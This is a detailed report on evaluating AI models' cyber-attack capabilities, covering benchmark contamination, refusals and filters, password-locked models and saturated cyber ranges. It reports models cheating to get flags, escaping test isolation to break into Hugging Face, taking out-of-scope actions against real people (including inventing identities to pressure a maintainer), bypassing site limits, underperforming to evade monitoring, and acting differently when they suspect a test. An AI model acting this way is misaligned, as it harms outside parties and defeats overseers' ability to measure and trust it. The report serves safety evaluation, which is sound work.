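The researchers' software turns each transcript into a timeline of actions and results and finds the first place where the flag appears. An AI judge then looks for an earlier step in which the agent really attacked the target. When a flag first appeared in the model's reasoning, human experts decided whether the model had worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

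| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the target, after an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| From the target, with no attack shown | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Remembered and looked-up flags were rare. Nearly nine times as many were exposed in the target, which is usually a fault in the challenge. Not all of these are false successes, because reading a file may be the intended solution to an easy puzzle, and Milner and colleagues accept that a human reviewer can't always tell whether it was. When security researchers judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the software's verdicts, they agreed with 93.5% of the verified attacks and 86.7% of the cases with no attack. At the second rate, about 20 of the 151 exposed flags may be misclassified.

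Counting only the flags in the first row as successes lowered the models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. Milner and colleagues give these figures in percent, but only percentage points fit the totals, since the other rows contain 286 flags, or about 20% of all attempts. This rule seems too strict for a test of skill, because breaking a cipher by reasoning also shows skill. If the 115 flags in the second row also count as successes, the average drop is about 12 points.

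The rule is too lenient in one respect. Like Palisade's check, it doesn't catch a model that remembers how to solve a challenge but not the flag itself, so the 17 remembered or looked-up flags don't measure the full effect of contamination.

The share of flags with neither an attack nor a valid derivation behind them varied much more by benchmark than by model, from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small collection of CTFs, to 31.0% on Cybench. The stricter rule also reordered the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.60, although with six models a few swaps are enough to lower it that far.

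Milner and colleagues looked for a simpler way to detect unsupported flags and didn't find one. A keyword check on the command that produced the flag raised an alarm for 29.0% of unsupported flags and 28.2% of flags with a verified attack. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a lucky find in another, depending on what came before it.

### The conflict over internet access

Real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may understate what they could do with a model. CAISI saw models use it legitimately to install software, read documentation and consult a public database of factorised numbers. But internet access also lets models find published answers. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion, a study in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07% and several of the flags came from public solutions. Some of that gain was probably legitimate research,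 but it's impossible to tell how much from the two scores.

New tasks with no published solution would prevent models from finding the answers online without cutting off their internet access. They would not protect outsiders, because a model could still attack someone else's computer while looking for an answer. Three organisations disclosed such incidents within two weeks in the summer of 2026.

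On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing on ExploitGym had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the test's solutions. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full capability. An internal research model that it never planned to release carried out most of the activity.

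OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links the behaviour to tasks that the models couldn't solve. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents had already obtained a correct flag by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that ExploitGym also checks whether an attack used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise the score.

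These runs are worthless as an ExploitGym result, but they are stronger evidence than most benchmark scores that the models can attack well-defended systems without seeing the source code. They don't give a success rate, because agents that should have worked separately found ways to share discoveries and divide up the work. Pass@k and the upper bounds for repeated failures both assume independent attempts, so a tester who didn't notice the sharing would have calculated them wrongly.

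AISI's security staff discovered its incident a week later, when they noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

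AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no model escaped containment in this case. It had also turned off the developers' misuse filters. Both choices were meant to match what a capable attacker would have. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The 9 runs out of 43 don't give a reliable rate for Mythos 5, because some later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left online.

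OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By September, a wider search had raised the total from three incidents to four, all in environments built by Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

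On 9 October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding more unintended actions on real websites, in tests unrelated to hacking. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of these as persistence, meaning the model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. The suspension will last until Anthropic can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. When Anthropic tested its new blocking tools, they stopped all the reported cases, which is encouraging, but behaviour that nobody has seen yet would be harder to block.

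### Countermeasures and their costs

A simple precaution is to make sure that every task can be solved without cheating. AISI's worst example of cheating, in which a model tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems from outside, happened on a task that a configuration error had made impossible. Misworded prompts in some runs of its July test also made the task look unsolvable within the rules. Milner and colleagues describe two agents that couldn't reach their targets and got the flag another way, one by remembering it and the other by looking it up. Broken tasks aren't the only cause, since some agents in AISI's incident had all the instructions they needed and still went out of scope. Checking solvability also requires a worked solution for each task, which is laborious to produce for hard targets and may be impossible for open-ended ones.

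Private or newly written tasks protect against memorised and published answers, but they take expert time to produce, outsiders can't check them, and their results are harder to compare with older ones. CTFusion's agents scored 14.4% on a reused public benchmark and 6.3% in live competitions, but the live challenges may simply have been harder.

Isolating the network protects both the answers and other people's computers, but it rules out some legitimate methods. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise in which coding tests run fully offline, while models in security tests can install software and visit a list of approved sites. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers of its unreleased models to allow no internet access by default and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Anthropic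 paused outside security tests of those models until such rules were in place, which delayed results.

A simulated internet, built from local copies of websites and services, keeps some of the realism. Somebody has to build and update the copies, and a model may fail because a page it needs is missing, or it may use the real site instead. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model submitted a real government form after the practice copy either failed to load or closed. Models that expect simulated websites may also treat real ones as harmless, as happened in the July incidents. Anthropic now recommends telling a model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access, because the instruction still holds if the isolation fails.

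The prompt's rules have to forbid everything the evaluators consider cheating and nothing else. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt banned looking up further information about the flaw, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code, as human researchers do. A model that obeyed the ban would have scored lower than one that ignored it. The new prompt allows the download but forbids published exploits and analyses.

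Testers can keep the grader and the answers on a separate computer and add checks that the model doesn't know about. This takes extra engineering, and hidden checks can wrongly reject valid solutions. Live monitoring can end a run as soon as the model leaves the permitted scope, but every false alarm cuts off an honest attempt. False alarms lower the score if the harness records those attempts as failures, so testers need to report how many runs the monitor stopped.

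Reading transcripts afterwards catches some of what the other measures miss. It is slow, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may not allow enough time for it. It can also end with no usable result. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and cites it as an example of how cheating can invalidate a result entirely.

### Scores with and without disputed runs

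After reviewers find the suspect runs, testers have to decide how to count them. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the oracle passes 80 of the 200 attempts. Reviewers find that 60 of the 80 used the intended flaw, 12 copied the flag from a website, and 8 broke into the target through a flaw the testers hadn't noticed.

| Counting rule | Successes | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
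| Every flag counts | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| Copied flags count as failures | 68 | 200 | 34% |
| Only the intended flaw counts | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| All 20 suspect runs left out | 60 | 180 | 33% |

The 40% figure is misleading for any purpose because it includes the 12 copied flags. Leaving out all the suspect runs assumes that the model would have succeeded in them as often as in the others. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, the resulting 33% overstates how often the model can succeed through the intended flaw. Counting copied flags as failures can understate the model's capability, because a model that finds the answer on turn two might have solved the task without it.

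The testers could rerun the 12 copied attempts without internet access. If three succeeded, the score would be 35.5% with the unintended flaws and 31.5% without them. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the model would get a second try at tasks where it may already have been stuck.

Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 32% or more. The model meets that threshold if the promise concerns breaking into systems by any route, but falls just below it if the promise concerns exploiting a given flaw. A single published score would not show that the decision depends on eight runs and on which of these abilities the developer meant.

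## Refusals, withheld effort and further training

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, whereas refusals, filters and low effort can make it look less capable. Developers train refusals into the model, so removing them usually takes more training. A filter is separate software that monitors the model, and the developer can switch it off. Low effort is harder to deal with, because the model may simply appear to lack the ability.

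### One model under two sets of safeguards

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Fable's filters block a high-risk request, such as one to write an exploit, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

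Anyone who runs an exploit-writing benchmark on Fable may therefore be measuring mostly Opus 4.8. When Anthropic tested the cyber capability of the previous version, Fable 5.1, the filters consistently intervened, so the model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic left out Fable 5.1's cyber scores and tested its counterpart, Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off. Mythos 5.1 wrote full exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on a set of Firefox flaws, an ability that tests of Fable 5.1 alone would have barely revealed.

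Filters can also lower scores on tasks unrelated to hacking. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) discusses Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computational biology. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to the cyber filters. The 5.1-point gap is statistically borderline. paddo considers it real because each score has a standard error of about two points, but the difference between two independent scores would then have a standard error of 2.8 points. Anthropic's explanation is better evidence, because the company can see which tasks the filters interrupted.

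On two other benchmarks, Anthropic gave Fable a zero for every task on which the filters intervened. So a blocked request can reduce a score to an older model's level or to zero, depending on the set-up. Testers need to record which model answered each request and how they scored the blocked ones.

### Matching the version to the decision

| Question | Version to test |
|---|---|
| How strong do the model's safeguards need to be? | Filters off and refusals trained away |
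| What could someone do with a stolen or openly released copy? | The same version, with further training |
| What could a member of the public do with the product? | The public product, tested by people trying to get past its safeguards |
| Would the model help a company's own security team? | The product at the access level the team will have |

Fable's weak cyber performance is useful evidence on the third question but misleading on the first. Answering the third question also takes more than an ordinary benchmark run, because a determined attacker will not stop at the first refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The harm that could come from the other 8.5% depends on what the underlying model can do, so OpenAI needs to measure both refusals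 and capability.

### Getting a version with fewer safeguards

During development, Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has no safeguards. It also gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. METR, for example, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and could see the model's reasoning. Governments also get access before release, and Help Net Security reports that AISI tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Outside testers need the developer's cooperation because they can't switch off filters that run on the developer's computers.

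A model may still refuse tasks when its filters are turned off. When Anthropic checked transcripts for deliberate underperformance, it used the helpful-only version for chemical and biological tests, where ordinary versions tend to refuse. For the cyber tests it used ordinary Mythos 5.1, so refusals could still have lowered some cyber scores. Refusals can't have had much effect on the Firefox test, where the model succeeded 98% of the time.

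OpenAI's published cyber results for GPT-6 Astra come from Daybreak Blue, an access level meant for defensive security work, not from the default product. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench at that level, so any remaining safeguards did not lower its score on that test, but they might on harder ones.

Two testers could also get different scores from the same model, because OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI's monitoring may also stop a legitimate task, particularly a long one. On the API, the task simply ends, and a harness that doesn't check for this would record a failure.

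In one of its own tests, OpenAI ran the safeguards in "observation-only mode", which let it see how the model behaved without interrupting it. Testers could use such a mode to count successful runs and estimate how many of them the public product would have blocked.

Evaluators who test a model before its release also need to state which version they tested. METR's version of the 5.2 model was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A pre-release version could also be better or worse at security than the released one.

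### Inconsistent refusals

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company used Claude Mythos Preview to search more than fifty of its own code repositories. The model didn't have the extra safeguards of public models, but it still refused some legitimate security work. In one case, it found and confirmed several serious memory flaws, then declined to write a demonstration exploit. The refusals were inconsistent, and even the same request could get a different answer on another run.

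Cloudflare's concern was that such refusals are too unreliable to serve as a safety barrier. For testers, they add an error that repeated attempts may or may not reveal. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of the attempts it takes on, whatever the task, but refuses half of all attempts. Its score is

0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

Suppose a model refuses half of its attempts and succeeds on 60% of the rest, so its single-attempt score is 30%. If the refusals are random, the model will solve about 97% of tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10). If it always refuses the same half of the tasks, its single-attempt score is still 30%, but its pass@10 can't rise above 50%.

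Excluding refused attempts would give 60% in both cases, which is too high if the refused tasks are harder than the others. They may well be harder in security tests, because writing an exploit often takes more skill than finding a flaw and is also more likely to trigger a refusal.

A model may also accept a task and stop too soon. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench with and without a message telling it to keep trying. The message raised the average from 11.80 to 12.61 of the benchmark's 16 capabilities. This small gain suggests that the model had sometimes stopped when it could have gone further.

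### What further training can reveal

Testers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Unlike prompting, this changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds, so it can bring out a skill even if nobody has found a prompt that does.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that supplies the skill doesn't count, so a model that can translate French words only with a dictionary in its prompt doesn't possess the ability to translate them.

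Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill as well as bring out one it already had, and the amount of training needed helps testers tell which happened. If a model gets much better at thousands of different programming problems after seeing one worked solution, it must already have had most of the skill, because one solution can't contain everything needed to solve them. If it needs thousands of example exploits and improves only on very similar targets, the training has probably taught it something new. Many cases will fall in between. Testers could also give the same training to a comparable model known to lack the skill and see whether it improves as much.

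If attackers have a copy of the weights, it doesn't matter whether further training reveals a hidden skill or teaches a new one, because they can train the model themselves and the result is dangerous either way. If they can only send prompts, counting a newly taught skill would overstate the threat.

### Models trained to hide a skill

It is hard to know whether an elicitation method has found everything, because testers rarely know what a model is hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding the skills themselves. They trained a model to give a strong model's answers when a password appeared in the prompt and a weak model's answers when it didn't. The training data for a set of problems x was

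{(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}.

The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password. The score with the password showed how much performance was hidden. In the programming test, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model unless it saw the password. The other main tests covered mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions.

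Fine-tuning on good solutions worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password. The main exception was explaining mistakes in code, where training on reference answers left the model well short of its score with the password.

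The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When a weaker model supplied the examples, the locked model outperformed it but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise if a model became better at writing exploits than the experts who supply the examples.

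Testers without good examples can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the task and training reinforces the successful attempts. Security tests suit this method because an oracle can check each attempt, but the method only works if the model occasionally succeeds. Greenblatt and colleagues used it to recover most of the hidden skill in programming. They did worse in mathematics, where the weak answers that the locked model imitated were almost never right. Grading answers on a scale, instead of as right or wrong, sped up training somewhat but made little difference to the results.

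A password lock may be easier to remove than a skill that a model hides for other reasons. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models on an artificial task with the lock built in from the start. Unlocking those models took two to four times as many examples, which was still a small number. They didn't test models that resist further training.

### Improving an agent for under $36

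Wei and colleagues reported that an agent that improved itself without expert help gained more than 40% on InterCode CTF. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly released model that anyone could modify, and split the 90 solvable tasks into 54 for practice and 36 for testing.

Wei and colleagues tried extra attempts, extra turns, rewritten instructions and having the model design a better workflow for the agent. They also fine-tuned the model on 33 successful practice runs of its own. Five passes through these runs improved its results on the test tasks, no matter how many attempts it had.

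The agent originally solved 58% of the test tasks in one attempt. The best method, rewriting the instructions, raised this to at least 81% for less than $36 of computing. This comparison favors the new instructions because the improved score allowed several attempts. Against a target that permits only one try, an attacker would have to rely more on training or workflow design beforehand, and both took too much computing to match that gain within this budget.

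The exact size of the gain is also uncertain because there were only 36 test tasks. The model is old, and agents with better scaffolds had already solved nearly all of InterCode CTF. The study is still a good reason to test open models after cheap modification, since their developers can't stop anyone from modifying them.

### When a model suspects a test

By 2026, developers were also checking whether their own models behave differently during tests. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of Anthropic's behavioural audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate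 of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured one such change. In a task with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment measured behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns cheating, not hidden skill. But if a model acts differently when it thinks someone is testing it, its effort may change too.

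Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would weaken a claim of inability even more. Anthropic had an AI grader review 300 transcripts of Mythos 5.1's cyber tests and found no sign of it. The 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1% if the grader would have recognised every case, which is a big assumption. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but it means a transcript with no sign of sandbagging is weak evidence of full effort.

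When a model fails a task, it may have refused or withheld effort, a doubt that doesn't arise when it succeeds. A developer's claim that a model can't do something has stronger support if the model still fails after fine-tuning on good examples, although the model could still be resisting the training.

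## Test targets difficult enough for the strongest models

Even with no refusals, a large budget and a good scaffold, a model can get a misleading score if the tasks are too easy for it. Once it solves nearly all of them, the tasks limit its score and a better harness can reveal little more, which testers call saturation. A model that already solves 98% of a test can gain at most two percentage points from a better scaffold, even if the same scaffold would double its score on harder targets.

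A saturated test establishes the capability ceiling for its own tasks, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but it doesn't measure capability on harder tasks.

### ExploitBench from May to September 2026

ExploitBench went from very hard to saturated in less than four months. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley reported that, with the plain runner, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 V8 flaws to run its own code. None of the eight public models did this with any of the flaws. By 1 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, according to OpenAI.

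Astra succeeded on all 41 flaws, so the earlier models' failures weren't due to impossible tasks. But Astra's own limit is still unknown. At 95% confidence, 41 out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 93% on flaws of the same kind. A later model that fails once in a thousand tries could therefore get the same score as one that fails once in fifteen.

OpenAI also suspected contamination, which seems reasonable because Lee and Brumley had put their code, test environments and public-model transcripts online, including GPT-5.5's one full exploit. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On this set, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used many fewer output tokens. In the process, it found two zero-days and used them in an exploit.

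noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra's score on the new set at 39.0%. The drop from 100% doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because the new flaws may also be harder. OpenAI chose only high-severity ones, and they come from more recent versions of V8. Whatever the cause, a score of 39% leaves room for a better model or a better harness to show an improvement.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

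AISI's simulated networks show the same process on longer attacks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four separate sections. AISI divides the attack on it into 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to full control of it. In a second network, Cooling Tower, the model attacks the systems that run industrial equipment. Experts planted a chain of flaws in each network, and the model starts with network access. Folkerts and colleagues at AISI published the design in 2026. They gave models a simple agent and up to 100 million tokens per run.

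Planting a route guarantees that the range is solvable, so a failure is the model's or the harness's. Counting steps also gives partial credit. The drawback of a chain is that a model stuck on step 12 never gets to try step 13, however good it might be at it. Long chains also punish small weaknesses. If a model had a 95% chance of getting through each step, it would complete all 32 in only

0.95³² ≈ 19%

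of runs. At 98% per step, it would finish 52%.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Since three runs finished, the other seven must have averaged only about 18 steps. So Mythos Preview often stopped only a little further along than Opus 4.6, but sometimes got past the obstacle and finished.

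Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower at first. It got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching any industrial equipment, so the attempt didn't test its skill with industrial systems.

AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With ten runs each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

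The first version was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so AISI expected it to get further with more tokens. The newer version levelled off in McFadyen and colleagues' data, probably because it had too few steps left to complete. A flat curve therefore doesn't always mean that the model has reached the limit of its ability.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run at that budget was affordable, costing roughly $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, an openly released model. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from GLM-5.2's progress whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The Decoder reports that by then, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the range, only months after the first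 model had finished it.

### Keeping a test usable with a token limit

AISI's shorter tasks became saturated too, so it kept the token budget small. It uses these tasks to calculate time horizons at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. The second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI couldn't say precisely how much better.

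To find a model's horizon, testers need tasks long enough for its success rate to fall below 80%, but AISI had too few. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time and the sixth whenever AISI removed the limit. Their horizons must therefore be longer than most or all of the tasks, so any estimate depends on the shape of the curve that AISI fits.

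Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps scores low enough to compare with those of older models, but it understates what the newer ones can do. It also changes what the horizon measures, because a model that learns to solve the same tasks with fewer tokens gets a longer horizon without being able to do anything new.

The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The doubling rate is still useful for showing the direction and rough speed of progress, particularly since METR's results on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But the 16-minute figure applies to Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, and shouldn't be read as the length of the longest attack the model could carry out.

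### Zero Energy

Handicapping models can keep an old test useful for longer, but finding a stronger model's limit requires a harder target. AISI spent five months building one, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, it has three separately administered Windows networks for corporate, management and research use, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection on the machines.

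AISI planted no route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The model started on an attacker's computer with network access but no login details. AISI told it only the goal, which was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password. The oracle was as simple as a CTF's, because the model passed by submitting the correct string.

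Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones, failed every time.

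| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 runs | Not completed | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly all steps | – | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
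| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 runs |

GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours reported in many headlines was the time for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

Zero Energy was thus saturated for the Astra models the first time AISI used it. The success rates can't separate the two models, and even 12 out of 12 only shows, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is above about 78%. Time and cost can still distinguish models after success rates saturate, and here GPT-6.2 Astra needed well under half as much of either as the other model. But they only show how quickly and cheaply a model can carry out this attack, not whether it could carry out a harder one.

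The range had no planted route, so until Astra solved it, Sol's failures might have meant that there was no way in. Astra's success showed that there was one, which made Sol's failures evidence about Sol, or at least about Sol in that harness.

### What helped the models and what held them back

Several conditions of the test matter for reading the result, and they don't all point the same way.

The router error probably helped most. It let the models reach protected internal servers directly from their starting computer, so they skipped the intended first stage of the attack, breaking into the machines on the outside of the network. They still had no passwords. AISI describes the starting position as assumed compromise, meaning the test began as if an intruder had already got inside.

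AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. That may have mattered because the test's goal was a stored password. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. No security staff watched the network, so a model could attack for 15 hours without trying to avoid detection.

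Switching off OpenAI's safeguards didn't weaken the network, but it means the results don't measure what an ordinary customer could do with Astra.

However, the models had no internet access or human guidance, and AISI thinks a better scaffold or a bigger budget could have improved the results. Unlike most real networks, the test network also had no forgotten old machines or employees to deceive, both of which often give attackers an easier way in.

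The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the network the models attacked, but it doesn't apply to the one AISI meant to build. With the router fixed and Credential Guard on, the success rate might be below 100%, and more runs on the faulty version can't show how far below. The faults can't have made the test easy, though, because Sol failed every time and the Astra models had to devise experiments and build their own tools, something AISI hadn't seen models do on its earlier ranges.

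The next version will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The chance of success from outside is

P(getting in) × P(reaching the goal once inside).

AISI's first test mostly measured the second factor. If a model got in only a quarter of the time but always reached the goal once inside, its success rate from outside would be 25%.

### Real systems without planted flaws

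Zero Energy had no planted route, but it was still a network built for a test. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real products instead. As companies release new versions, they provide new targets, which should make the benchmark harder to exhaust.

Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from details such as the programming language, how readable and exposed the code is, what access the model starts with and how many flaws it would probably have to combine. For a phone or router, Irregular starts with the difficulty of the most similar piece of software, then multiplies that by factors for the attacker's entry point, the goal and the device's settings. It places each challenge in one of four bands, from Easy to Elite.

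Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of 226 challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. The gap was much smaller on Irregular's shorter, well-defined tasks, because Sol was already close to the maximum score. In simulated network attacks, for example, Sol averaged 94% and Astra 100%. From those scores alone, the two models would look nearly equal.

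The predictions look less successful. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. So below the Elite band, the labels don't reliably predict which challenges are difficult for these models, and solving a Hard challenge isn't by itself good evidence of greater skill. The totals don't depend on the labels, but they mix two abilities, because some challenges use an old version with a known flaw and others require finding a new flaw.

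Astra found a new flaw in a widely used database that let it run its own code on the server, including on the latest release. It also found a new flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox. An attacker would need a second flaw to take over a normally configured browser. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The 140 unsolved challenges leave plenty of room to measure stronger models, although some of them may be impossible.

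### How the results led to a "Critical" rating

OpenAI used results like these to decide what precautions Astra needed. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention.
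- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, one level below Critical. After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out Critical, which is the right way to treat a lower bound near a threshold. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra met the definition of Critical, the first of its models to do so.

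The perfect ExploitBench score is the least relevant to the definition, because that test supplies a known flaw and its patch. The two zero-days that Astra used on the newer V8 set are more relevant. The best evidence comes from assessments led by security experts. In these, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

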